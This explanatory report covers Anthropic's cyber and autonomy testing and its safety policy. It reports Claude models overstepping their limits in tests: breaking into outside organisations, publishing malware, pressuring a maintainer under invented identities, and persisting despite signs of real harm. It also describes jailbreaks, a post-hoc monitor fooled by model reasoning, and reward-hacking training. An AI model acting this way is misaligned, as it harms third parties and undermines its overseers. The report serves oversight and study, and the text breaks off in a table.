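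The team put a program and its source code in a container cut off from the internet and gave Mythos Preview a prompt of about a paragraph asking it to find a vulnerability. Many copies of the model worked at once, each on a different file so that they wouldn't all find the same bug. They started with the files that Claude had ranked as most likely to contain one. Each copy could run the program to test for suspected bugs. Another copy then judged whether each reported bug was real and important.

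The table compares the two models on three tasks.

| Task | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Writing exploits for known flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine | 2 successes in several hundred attempts | 181 successes |
| Crashing open-source programs (about 7,000 starting points, severity graded 1 to 5) | One crash at level 3, none higher | Ten at level 5, which means full control of the program |
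| Taking over a FreeBSD server through a 17-year-old flaw | Succeeded with human guidance | Found and exploited the flaw alone |

The Firefox exploits worked against the JavaScript engine, the part of the browser that runs a web page's code. An attacker would still have to escape the sandbox, the barrier between a web page and the rest of the computer. In other tests, Mythos Preview wrote exploits that escaped browser sandboxes, though the team worked with it on at least one of the most serious browser attacks.

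Some of the flaws were very old. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash a machine remotely. The team found it in a batch of a thousand runs that cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found the flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed.

An old flaw is not necessarily a dangerous one, though. Mythos Preview also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video library. Human reviewers had missed it, as had fuzzers, which feed a program random input and watch for crashes. Carlini and colleagues thought the flaw would be hard to turn into a working attack.

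Engineers at Anthropic with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find a way to take over a program remotely, and had a working exploit the next morning. This suggests that the model can greatly increase what non-experts are able to do, but it is an anecdote about Anthropic's own employees, with no comparison group.

Mythos Preview found many flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, that an attacker could trigger remotely. But after several thousand scans, it still couldn't exploit any of them remotely because of the kernel's layers of defence. It could only give full control to someone who already had an ordinary account on the machine, sometimes by combining as many as four flaws.

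That limit lasted about six months. In October, Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) described five attack chains that an unreleased model had built. In an attack chain, each flaw makes the next step possible. One chain took over a Linux server remotely, with no action by a user, if the server was using a particular networking feature.

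The other four chains varied in seriousness. The Chrome attack needed only a visit to a malicious page. Google had patched 62 Chrome flaws from the same project, including 13 that could help an attacker escape the sandbox, according to Kumari's *Unreleased Claude model found attack chains in Chrome, Safari*. The Windows attack could crash a machine but not take it over. The Android attack required a stolen phone. Anthropic said Google had fixed the Android problem too, but The Hacker News couldn't find the fix in public records, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropicの未公開AI、複数の脆弱性を組み合わせた攻撃コードを開発* (2026).

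### How Anthropic checks and reports the flaws

Most of the early findings were memory errors, in which a program reads or writes memory that it shouldn't. Standard tools detect these errors very reliably. When the team sent Mozilla 112 such bugs that Opus 4.6 had found, all of them were real. Logic errors are harder to confirm. A login page that lets in the wrong person may not cause a memory error, so someone has to work out what the programmer intended.

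Anthropic hires outside security firms to reproduce Claude's findings and judge their severity. In an early sample of 198 reports, the human reviewers gave the same severity rating as Claude in 89% of cases and came within one level in 98%.

Anthropic then tells the maintainers privately and gives them time to write a fix. Under its disclosure policy, it publishes the details within 135 days of reporting the flaw. In the meantime it publishes a hash, a string of characters computed from its report. When the report comes out, anyone can recompute the hash to check that Anthropic hasn't changed the text. Until then, outsiders can't tell whether the flaw is serious, or even real.

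### How many have maintainers fixed?

Anthropic's public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026) shows how many flaws the company has found in open-source software. The table compares the dashboard's November figures with those Coopersmith copied in May in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026).

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
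| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws known to be patched | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |

The share of reported flaws that had been patched doubled, but the number without a known patch rose from about 1,500 to almost 4,500. People who haven't installed the available patches also remain vulnerable.

Claude had also produced many more candidates than anyone had checked. Of the November total of 37,966, the outside firms had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 6,009 as real, or 94.2% of those reviewed. That percentage includes flaws that somebody else had already reported and ones that the maintainers are unlikely to fix. It may not hold for the other 31,590 candidates, because Anthropic gave priority to the ones that looked most serious.

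Anthropic sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports directly to maintainers without an outside check, though some maintainers had asked for unreviewed findings. It acknowledges that these reports may include false positives. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the curl data-transfer tool, received 45 reports from Anthropic and had to check them himself. Of the 34 he had analysed by early November, he found that 19 weren't vulnerabilities and confirmed six as low-severity, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). That is an error rate of more than half, but one project can't establish the rate for thousands of reports.

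Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security vendor VulnCheck, has followed the figures since the spring. In November he counted only 217 fixed flaws in Anthropic's ledger, the public list that contains the hashes. Of the ledger's 7,349 entries, 1,654 were duplicates and Anthropic had withdrawn another 419. Garrity said this raised questions about the 94.2% figure.

His count differs from the dashboard's 629 because he included only flaws that the ledger marks as fixed. Delays may explain part of the gap, since VulnCheck had earlier found that Anthropic updated the ledger rarely and in bulk. Infosecurity Magazine compared the 217 fixes with all 37,966 candidates, which is also misleading because maintainers can't fix flaws that nobody has reported to them. The share of reported flaws that have been fixed is a fairer measure, and at 12% it is still low.

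Anthropic's explanation in May was that the bottleneck had moved from finding flaws to checking, reporting and patching them. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down, according to eWeek's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws*, and serious bugs took about two weeks to fix on average. In October Anthropic introduced a scanner that lets maintainers request findings and sort through them on their own. This gives them control over the pace, but Garrity objected that it shifts work onto the volunteers the project had promised to help.

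### Project Glasswing and the head start

Anthropic didn't release Mythos Preview to the public, but gave selected companies and open-source developers access through a programme called Project Glasswing. The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation (Anthropic, 2026). Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that the model's skill at building exploits was one of the main reasons for the restriction. They were most concerned that it could turn flaws into complete attacks.

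The plan was to let defenders repair important software before attackers had a similar model. Carlini and colleagues argued that AI would eventually help defenders more than attackers, as fuzzers had, but that attackers might have the advantage in the short term if labs released models carelessly. The head start only helps if defenders finish the repairs in time, so the slow patching is a problem for the plan.

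The dashboard covers only flaws that Anthropic reported in open-source software, so it doesn't show everything the partners achieved. By late May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Many of these were probably in the partners' own products, which the partners can fix themselves, but the public can't check how many they fixed.

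Anthropic then widened access in June by inviting about 150 more organisations, as it announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). It also developed two products for what it calls Mythos-class models: Fable, for general release with strict safeguards, and Mythos, for approved users. That month the US government imposed export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic suspended access to both. The government had lifted the controls by 30 June, according to *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026). Anthropic then restored access to Mythos 5 for a limited group of US organisations and was free to release Fable 5 more widely.

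The newest versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, came out in November. They share an underlying model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). When a Fable user asks for an exploit, a classifier blocks the request and an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic said these blocks were about 60% less frequent than in the previous version and that the safeguards were just as robust. Organisations can apply for access to Mythos, and any company with a Claude Enterprise subscription can use it through a product that scans code for flaws. In seven months, Anthropic went from offering Mythos-class bug-finding to a small group of partners to selling it as an ordinary business service, while still restricting the model's use for attacks.

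Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published vulnerabilities, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5 without its safeguards. Because those flaws were already public, the models may have remembered some of them. The team had originally turned to zero-days to avoid this problem. Mozilla's experience is better evidence. Its engineer Brian Grinstead said each round of work with Claude had left "fewer, subtler bugs to find" in Firefox, yet Mythos 5.2 still roughly doubled Mythos 5.1's discovery figures. Firefox appears to be getting safer, but it still contains flaws that a better model can find.

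So far there is little sign of a surge in attacks. In August, Garrity said on the podcast Open Source Security (2026) that far more vulnerabilities were being reported than a year earlier, but that the number attackers had exploited wasn't growing. His data covered the first half of 2026, before Fable's wider release, so they can't show that release's effect. In November he said that attackers were exploiting almost none of the flaws found through Glasswing. This could mean that the flaws weren't worth an attacker's time, or that defenders had found them first.

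### Attacking a whole network

The best independent measurement of Mythos Preview comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. One of its tests is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average. Mythos Preview finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and a newer checkpoint, or saved version, of the model later finished it in 6 of 10. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* called the model "a step up" from earlier models.

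Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so the newer checkpoint may not be twice as good.

Small gains in reliability at each step can also greatly raise the chance of finishing a long task. Suppose each of the 32 steps has the same chance of success, *p*, and one failure ends the attempt. The chance of finishing is then *p*³². A model that finishes 30% of the time succeeds at each step about 96.3% of the time, and one that finishes 60% of the time succeeds about 98.4% of the time. Real steps differ in difficulty and a model can often retry, so this is only an illustration of how a model can go from never finishing an attack to finishing it regularly without a sudden change in its skill at each step.

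Like the networks in the Carnegie Mellon study, the range had no defenders, so the model wasn't penalized for mistakes that security software or staff might notice. The test showed whether it could find its way through a network but not whether it could do so unnoticed. It therefore couldn't show whether the model can reliably attack hardened networks by itself, though Help Net Security, in *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits*, reported that it can't. The result is more directly worrying for poorly defended networks, which are common.

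### What attackers have done with Claude

The clearest known case of a mostly automated attack came before Mythos Preview. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign by a group it believed was working for the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations and broke into a small number of them. The group persuaded Claude that the work was defensive testing for a security company.

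Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work, with people making a few important decisions in each operation. Claude also made mistakes that a practice range would have exposed at once, such as claiming to have login details that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its results. But they didn't need a model that could finish an attack without help, because they could supply the judgement it lacked and leave it the repetitive work on many targets.

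That campaign was unusual among the cases Anthropic has caught. In the team's study of 832 banned accounts, 67.3% had used AI to write or prepare malware. Only 6.5%, or about 54 accounts, had used AI to move from one machine to another inside a network, the skill the ranges test most directly. Most of these users apparently wanted help with one part of an attack. But the share of accounts that Anthropic rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% to 56% over the period.

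These percentages describe the people Anthropic caught, who may differ a lot from everyone who misuses Claude. Suppose 800 people use a chatbot to write malware and 200 use it to move through networks, and the company catches half of the first group but only a tenth of the second. It will ban 420 accounts, and the 20 that belong to people moving through networks will make up about 5% of the bans, even though those people are 20% of the misusers. The bias could also go the other way if long attacks leave more traces and are easier to detect.

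The rise in risk has the same problem. Attackers may have become more ambitious, or Claude more useful to them, but Anthropic may also have become better at detecting serious cases. The accounts also can't show what people do with models they run on their own computers, which Anthropic can't monitor. The September 2026 misuse report added cyberattack cases, but, like its biology cases, they don't show how common such misuse is.

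### Was Mythos Preview really a break from the past?

The security expert Bruce Schneier thought Anthropic had oversold Mythos. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he called Glasswing "a fantastic PR move" and said it was "just not true" that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. He found something "fishy" in the data and objected that Anthropic asked the public to trust it without releasing the details.

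Schneier's comparison and Anthropic's claims could both be right, because his comparison is about finding flaws and Anthropic's strongest evidence is about exploiting them. Opus 4.6, the previous model, was already good at finding flaws, and other companies' models may well have been too. But it wrote only 2 working exploits in a test where Mythos Preview wrote 181. Anthropic ran that test itself and compared Mythos Preview only with its own models.

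AISI's results make it hard to dismiss the jump as publicity. AISI later wrote that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had shown some of the largest jumps in cyber ability since it began testing. Both models date from April 2026, so Anthropic had little or no lead over OpenAI. AISI also said cyber ability had already been improving rapidly. The evidence is consistent with an unusually large improvement at a time when several companies' models were getting better at cyber tasks.

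Garrity accepts that AI is valuable for finding bugs, but says the evidence after seven months "still doesn't match the launch narrative". In June, VulnCheck had found it odd that the ledger omitted the one numbered vulnerability in Anthropic's original announcement, though Anthropic's dashboard has since listed it. Anthropic didn't respond to Infosecurity Magazine's request for comment on Garrity's November analysis. Its published answer to the general complaint is that fixes lag behind discoveries, and that people will be able to use the hashes to check its claims once the details come out.

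That answer is reasonable about secrecy, since publishing details of unpatched flaws would help attackers, but less convincing about the flaws' importance. Carlini and colleagues had projected that Mythos Preview's early findings would include over a thousand critical flaws if the human reviewers kept agreeing with Claude's ratings. Seven months later, there was still too little public information to confirm a number that large.

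### How quickly did others catch up?

Anthropic had expected other developers to build similar models, and one did so within about four months. In August 2026, the Chinese company Zhipu AI, also known as Z.ai, introduced GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that anyone can download and modify. Z.ai had trained it specifically to find vulnerabilities. Z.ai reported that the model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, ahead of Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

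The Frontier Red Team tested GLM-5.3 in September. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) concluded in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models like Mythos Preview "have now arrived" in attackers' hands. Kumari (2026) reported in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, a test based on flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, and Mythos Preview in 56. That difference is too small to mean much.

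On one of Anthropic's own tests, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target in 4 of 100 tasks, while Opus 4.6 and the previous GLM model never did. GLM-5.3's equal score with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench therefore shows that it passed the point where Opus 4.6 had been stuck, but not that it matches Mythos Preview at everything.

Government tests of the previous version also found a short delay. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) judged that GLM-5.2, released in June, was about as capable in cyber tasks as Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. AISI found the same four-month gap on its narrower tasks, but elsewhere it matched GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.5, released seven months earlier. Open models may therefore catch up more slowly on some kinds of work.

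Anthropic competes with Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3, and benefits if governments see open-weight models as dangerous, so its conclusions need outside support. Its conclusions about GLM-5.3's ability have some. CAISI published an assessment before Anthropic did and rated GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Irregular also found that the model could succeed at attacks with several stages. However, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that it broke instructions in separate tests, so some high scores may overstate its skill.

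GLM-5.3 and Claude differ more in their safeguards than in their hacking abilities. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's refusals in 64–100% of simulated attempts, but the same techniques failed against Claude with its safeguards on. Users can also weaken GLM-5.3's refusals by altering the downloaded model, and no company can then monitor or ban them. Fasano and colleagues acknowledged that defenders can use the model just as freely.

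The slow patching matters most here, because a published fix can show an attacker where the old flaw was. Carlini and colleagues had given Mythos Preview a list of 100 known Linux flaws. It chose 40 as promising and wrote working exploits for more than half of those. In September Anthropic's researchers gave a smaller version of GLM-5.3 public information about a recently disclosed Chrome flaw and another known one. The model combined the two flaws into an exploit in eight hours, with 20 minutes of human attention, for $20.40. At that price, an attacker can afford to try many newly published flaws against computers whose owners haven't installed the update.

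## What has testing shown about Claude acting on its own?

Anthropic also tests Claude's autonomy, meaning how much long technical work it can do without supervision, because a very capable model could be dangerous even if nobody intends harm. Such a model could speed up AI research so much that a company builds the next model before finishing its checks on the last one. It could also take harmful actions without an attacker, as Claude has since done during Anthropic's hacking tests.

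In 2025 Anthropic defined three levels of autonomy. A model at the lowest level could reliably do most tasks that take a junior software engineer at the company two to eight hours. A model at the next level could do the work of an entry-level researcher, and one at the highest could dramatically speed up AI development. Anthropic saw no "bright line" between the levels, but it expected a model at the highest level to pose very high risk by default.

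### The tests of Claude Opus 4

The table shows the main autonomy results for Opus 4. They are now history, since later models have far surpassed it.

| Test | Claude Opus 4's result | Anthropic's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Software problems that take a person over an hour | 16.6 of 42 solved (average of ten runs) | More than half |
| Removing near-duplicate lines from a data file | 15 of 46 trials succeeded (33%) | 20% of trials |
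| Making machine-learning code run faster | About 73× faster in the best run | 4× to 100×, depending on the version |
| Speeding up the training of a small language model | 3.0× on average | 4× |
| Writing a compiler for an unfamiliar programming language | 64% of basic tests passed | 90% |
| Small research projects like those of Anthropic's staff | 0.355 | 0.6 |
| Staff survey: could it replace a junior researcher? | 0 of 4 said yes | Half |

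Opus 4 clearly passed only the data task, and Anthropic then stopped using that task to rule out danger. The 73-fold speed-up came only from Claude's best attempt at optimising one kind of code, and the model still fell short on the hardest version.

The research projects were closer to the work Anthropic was worried about. Opus 4 did worse on them than the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 0.440. Anthropic suspected this was partly because it had tuned the prompts for the older model. If so, the test understated what Opus 4 could do, though its score was so far below the threshold that better prompts might not have raised it enough.

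The survey covered only four researchers. If a quarter of Anthropic's researchers had thought Opus 4 could replace a junior colleague, a random group of four would still have included none of them about 32% of the time. Anthropic had also planned to check whether the staff's median estimate of their productivity gain was below threefold, but it published only the answer about replacement.

### Measuring the speed of research

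By early 2026, newer models had brought all of Anthropic's AI research tests close to saturation, according to a thread that wunan quoted on the forum LessWrong. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* describes how Anthropic's February risk report relied on internal research tests, monitoring for signs that the company's research was speeding up, and another staff survey.

In May METR (2026) judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought the survey provided little evidence, partly because few people had taken part and because it had found in earlier research that people struggle to make such estimates accurately. It also objected that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of the work.

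Anthropic's current policy has a threshold for that kind of speed-up. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that two conditions must hold. Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI must be a plausible cause of the change, rather than something like extra computing power.

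In August Anthropic said it didn't believe its models had reached this point, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* Anthropic invited METR to examine the claim, and METR spent 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewing staff. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it "plausible" that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

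METR found that scores on Anthropic's combined index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and its best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

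In early November, Anthropic wrote in a filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this study, thought Anthropic had already met it. The disagreement may depend on how strictly one reads the second condition. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the speed to only about 1.7 times the old rate. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its Responsible Scaling Officer, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own and promised a report on where the company stands, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

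The twofold figure describes progress on "well specified tasks", according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, and much of research is not well specified. The evidence that the speed-up has lasted also depends on three unreleased models. The public models' scores alone could reflect a single jump at Mythos, as Mowshowitz noted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Outsiders can't check much of the other evidence because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

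Anthropic's staff estimated that its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. Even if they were right, that is consistent with a twofold speed-up in the company's research overall. If AI made half of the research go 12 times as fast and left the other half unchanged, the research as a whole would go only about 1.8 times as fast.

People still direct the research at Anthropic, and METR found that much of the gain came from using models as assistants, so a twofold speed-up doesn't show that Claude can do research alone. The speed-up is still relevant to the danger Anthropic wanted to detect, because faster progress leaves less time for safety checks even if people remain involved.

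### A shop and a robot dog

The Frontier Red Team has also tested Claude on work outside software. In Project Vend, which Anthropic published in June 2025, Claude managed a small automated shop in the company's office for about a month. In Project Fetch, published that November, the team tested how much Claude helped staff do complex tasks with a robot dog.

Running a shop in Project Vend required Claude to keep making sensible decisions for weeks, with real customers and no answer key, which the coding tests don't require. But it was one shop with no comparison, so it is more useful for finding unexpected problems than for measuring ability. Project Fetch was closer to an uplift trial, since people did the tasks with Claude's help. It is evidence about how a model might come to affect the physical world, but only indirect evidence about what Claude would do there alone.

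### Claude breaks into real organisations

Anthropic learned more by accident about how Claude acts on its own. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 23 July Anthropic began searching the records of its own hacking tests and stopped all its cyber evaluations. It identified three incidents the next day. It tried to notify the affected organisations on 27 July and made the incidents public on 30 July. Neither of the two organisations it had reached had noticed a break-in.

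All the incidents happened during capture-the-flag challenges built by Irregular. Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the test machines could reach the internet because of a misunderstanding between the companies. The prompt set no limits on where Claude could look for the flag. The models ran without the safeguards Anthropic puts on its public products, as is usual in such tests.

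Anthropic found a fourth case in August. It had happened in January, and the earliest of the other three in April. The table combines Anthropic's accounts with SC Media's summary.

| Model | What it did | What it appeared to believe | Did it stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 (January) | Broke into an outsider's machine, took login details and viewed one person's information | The machine was part of the exercise | It tried eight times to leave the task before the attack |
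| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company with nearly the same name as its fictional target, took user data and deleted an account | The company was real but part of the exercise | No, in any of four runs |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | The internet was a simulation | No, the session ran out of time |
| Internal research model | Broke into several outsiders' systems | It was on a copy of the internet, until it recognised a real company | Yes, after that |

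In three of the four cases, Claude turned to the outside world after getting stuck on the intended task. Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its fictional target, and the research model's target had shut down. Opus 4.6 had accidentally broken its target and then found no way to quit the exercise. A person in that position would have told the organisers, but nobody was watching the runs live.

The first search missed the January case because it overlooked a set of records in which Claude also had internet access. Anthropic found those records while collecting material for METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed those. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this wider search found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious.

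The July search had covered 141,006 runs, six of which led to a break-in, or about one in 23,500. That rate doesn't mean Claude is very unlikely to do this when it has the chance, because Anthropic chose runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access, whether or not it had. When Anthropic later reconstructed such a situation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time.

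### Misconfiguration or misalignment?

In July Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. CyberScoop reported that Anthropic had blamed its testing set-up and oversight, and The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* still took a similar view in September, saying the cause "was not a model deciding to break out". There is a good case for this reading, because Anthropic had told Claude that the environment was simulated, and a capture-the-flag challenge is an instruction to attack something. The same behaviour would have harmed nobody if the internet connection had been closed.

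The connection explains how Claude could do harm, but not why it carried on when it saw signs that its targets were real. In September Anthropic revised its account, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's own statements. Its fuller analysis found two kinds of misalignment. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to justify what it is already doing. The other was recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm.

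Mythos 5 was the most worrying case. Early in the run, it wrote that publishing the software would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but it then persuaded itself that the internet was simulated. Anthropic later showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence one piece at a time, and they judged 79% of it to be from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly recognised evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions.

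Part of that gap may have an innocent explanation. The copies saw the evidence without the earlier context, including the statement that everything was simulated, and Anthropic asked them directly whether it was real. A reasonable person who had been told that an exercise was fake would also discount some signs that it was real.

Replays of the incident are stronger evidence. Anthropic restarted the run shortly before Mythos 5 committed to its plan and added signs that the internet was real. The model then said its target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time either way. So recognising that it might harm someone had little effect on what the model did.

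Mythos 5 changed its behaviour only when Anthropic inserted a blunt statement that the target was a live machine on the public internet. It then never published the software by its original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do so. Reminders of the task's limits soon lost their effect. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% after it had taken three more steps. A single warning at the start of a run of nearly 1,900 actions may therefore offer little protection.

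The other models behaved differently. Opus 4.7 knew that its target was a real company but assumed it had permission, and it attacked much less often in replays with clues that it did not. In July, Anthropic had some hope that newer models behaved better, because the research model had decided to stop its attack. But that model continued the attack in most replays, so it may have stopped the first time by luck.

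An incident at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) makes it harder to attribute every case to misconfiguration. In a July test, AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. After failing to reach its assigned target, the model submitted malicious code to a real project on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. It also invented identities to press the maintainer into accepting the code, but the attempt failed.

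AISI found that the model often continued in replays even after being told repeatedly that its target was a real person with no part in the test, according to Kumari. Anthropic found that a blunt statement stopped the original attack, but AISI's result suggests that such warnings don't work reliably. In Anthropic's replays from one point, Mythos 5 began the GitHub attack 83% of the time, compared with 0–13% for three other models. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic called the behaviour severe.

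Misconfiguration and misalignment both contributed to the four incidents, and the evidence for misalignment is strongest for Mythos 5. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no cooperation between copies of the model and no attempt to hide what had happened. A model that does harm to finish its assignment is still dangerous, because users may give it an assignment it can't finish honestly.

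Newer models did better in Anthropic's reconstruction, but Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 still took harmful actions about 30% of the time. They did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the test can't show what they would have done on the real internet.

### What METR has and hasn't reported

Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic's investigation of itself. Anthropic also signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation, initially lasting eight weeks. The agreement gives METR access to transcripts and to employees, who may share confidential information. METR doesn't appear to have published the results. Its November study of research speed was a separate project.

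METR has published other work on misalignment at Anthropic, but it doesn't fill the gap. In October it reviewed the misalignment section of the company's August risk report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) calls itself "relatively lightweight" and is based only on the report.

METR reviewed Anthropic's February report on Claude Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible". It also suspected there was more misaligned behaviour that nobody had yet detected. That suspicion now looks right, because an early version of the model had already broken into an outsider's machine in January, and Anthropic didn't find out until August.

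### The pause and the changes

Anthropic paused outside partners' cyber tests of its unreleased models and briefly paused its own. For several weeks, it also paused the riskier parts of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards. Both kinds of cyber test and most of the paused training had resumed by the end of August, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

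Anthropic acknowledged that it had relied largely on one defence, the set-up of the test environment. It has added an automatic monitor that detects escape attempts and unexpected internet access, then blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Outside testers must now agree to isolate their test machines by default and check the isolation before they begin. They should also confirm that each challenge has a solution, which would have helped in the cases where Claude got stuck.

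Prompts must include explicit instructions about what is off limits, such as "You should not access the internet," which still applies if somebody has left a connection open. If a prompt only includes a statement like "You do not have internet access" and that turns out to be false, Claude may treat whatever it finds as part of the game.

Anthropic is also looking for the cause in training, and suspects that models learn recklessness from flawed practice tasks that reward cheating. To test this, it trained a model on 80 such tasks. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment and attacked outside systems, while Anthropic's ordinary models did not misbehave to the same degree. The experiment shows that flawed practice tasks can produce this behaviour, but Anthropic found no definite cause for the biased reasoning of Mythos 5.

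Anthropic's pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment this severe. Anthropic had never tried a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution, but it has since added one. When it ran its new defences on the old incidents, the live monitors reliably caught the behaviour. A slower monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's reasoning that the internet was simulated.

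## What must Anthropic do now when a test raises concern?

If a biology test raises concern today, Anthropic's policy requires the company to assess the risk, publish its reasoning and keep its existing protections. It doesn't require a pause. Until February 2026 the policy included what Anthropic called "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

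Version 3 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February, dropped that promise. It separates the protections Anthropic plans to apply whatever its competitors do from those it thinks every leading developer should apply. Anthropic argued that the danger to the world depends on what all developers do. It said that if one company stopped to improve its safeguards while others continued, it would lose its ability to do safety research, and the least careful companies would set the pace of development. Anthropic added that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for.

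The new version also puts less weight on whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. AI Safety Levels now describe only the protections Anthropic already has. For more capable models, the policy sets out what a developer should be able to argue about the risk, instead of listing the controls it must install.

### Risk Reports and roadmaps

The new Risk Reports come out every three to six months and cover all of Anthropic's public models, whereas a system card covers one model at its release. In each report Anthropic must estimate the risk that remains after its protections, state whether it thinks it has crossed any thresholds, and explain why the benefits justify the risk. Anthropic also promises to say when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if rival models make its own contribution look small. If it releases a model significantly more capable than any it has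 analysed, it must publish an analysis of that model without waiting for the next report.

Anthropic has since loosened some of these rules. In February, a Risk Report had to cover an unreleased model used inside the company if the model posed significant extra risk under any of the policy's thresholds, including the biological ones. By July, a report had to cover such a model only if that risk came from misalignment or automated research. The change is defensible because biological misuse is mainly a danger once outsiders can use a model, but someone could still steal an unreleased one.

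The February version also required "separate internal reviewers" to criticise each draft, while the July version only requires Anthropic to seek comprehensive internal feedback. Anthropic described its April edits, which included changes to the use of internal feedback, as mostly clarifications. But this change is more than a clarification if it lets a report's own writers supply the criticism.

The other new document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, sets public goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. These aren't firm commitments, and Anthropic grades its own progress. It says it will try not to weaken goals just because it can't meet them. At least one early goal was modest. Anthropic counted it as achieved in April because it had launched a set of ambitious research projects, but then replaced it with more detailed goals for those projects.

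### What remains binding, and who can waive it

The policy is voluntary, so its promises bind Anthropic only because the company made them publicly. A separate compliance framework covers how Anthropic meets its legal duties, such as those under California's AI law. The table lists the most relevant promises in the July version.

| Anthropic's promise | When it applies | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
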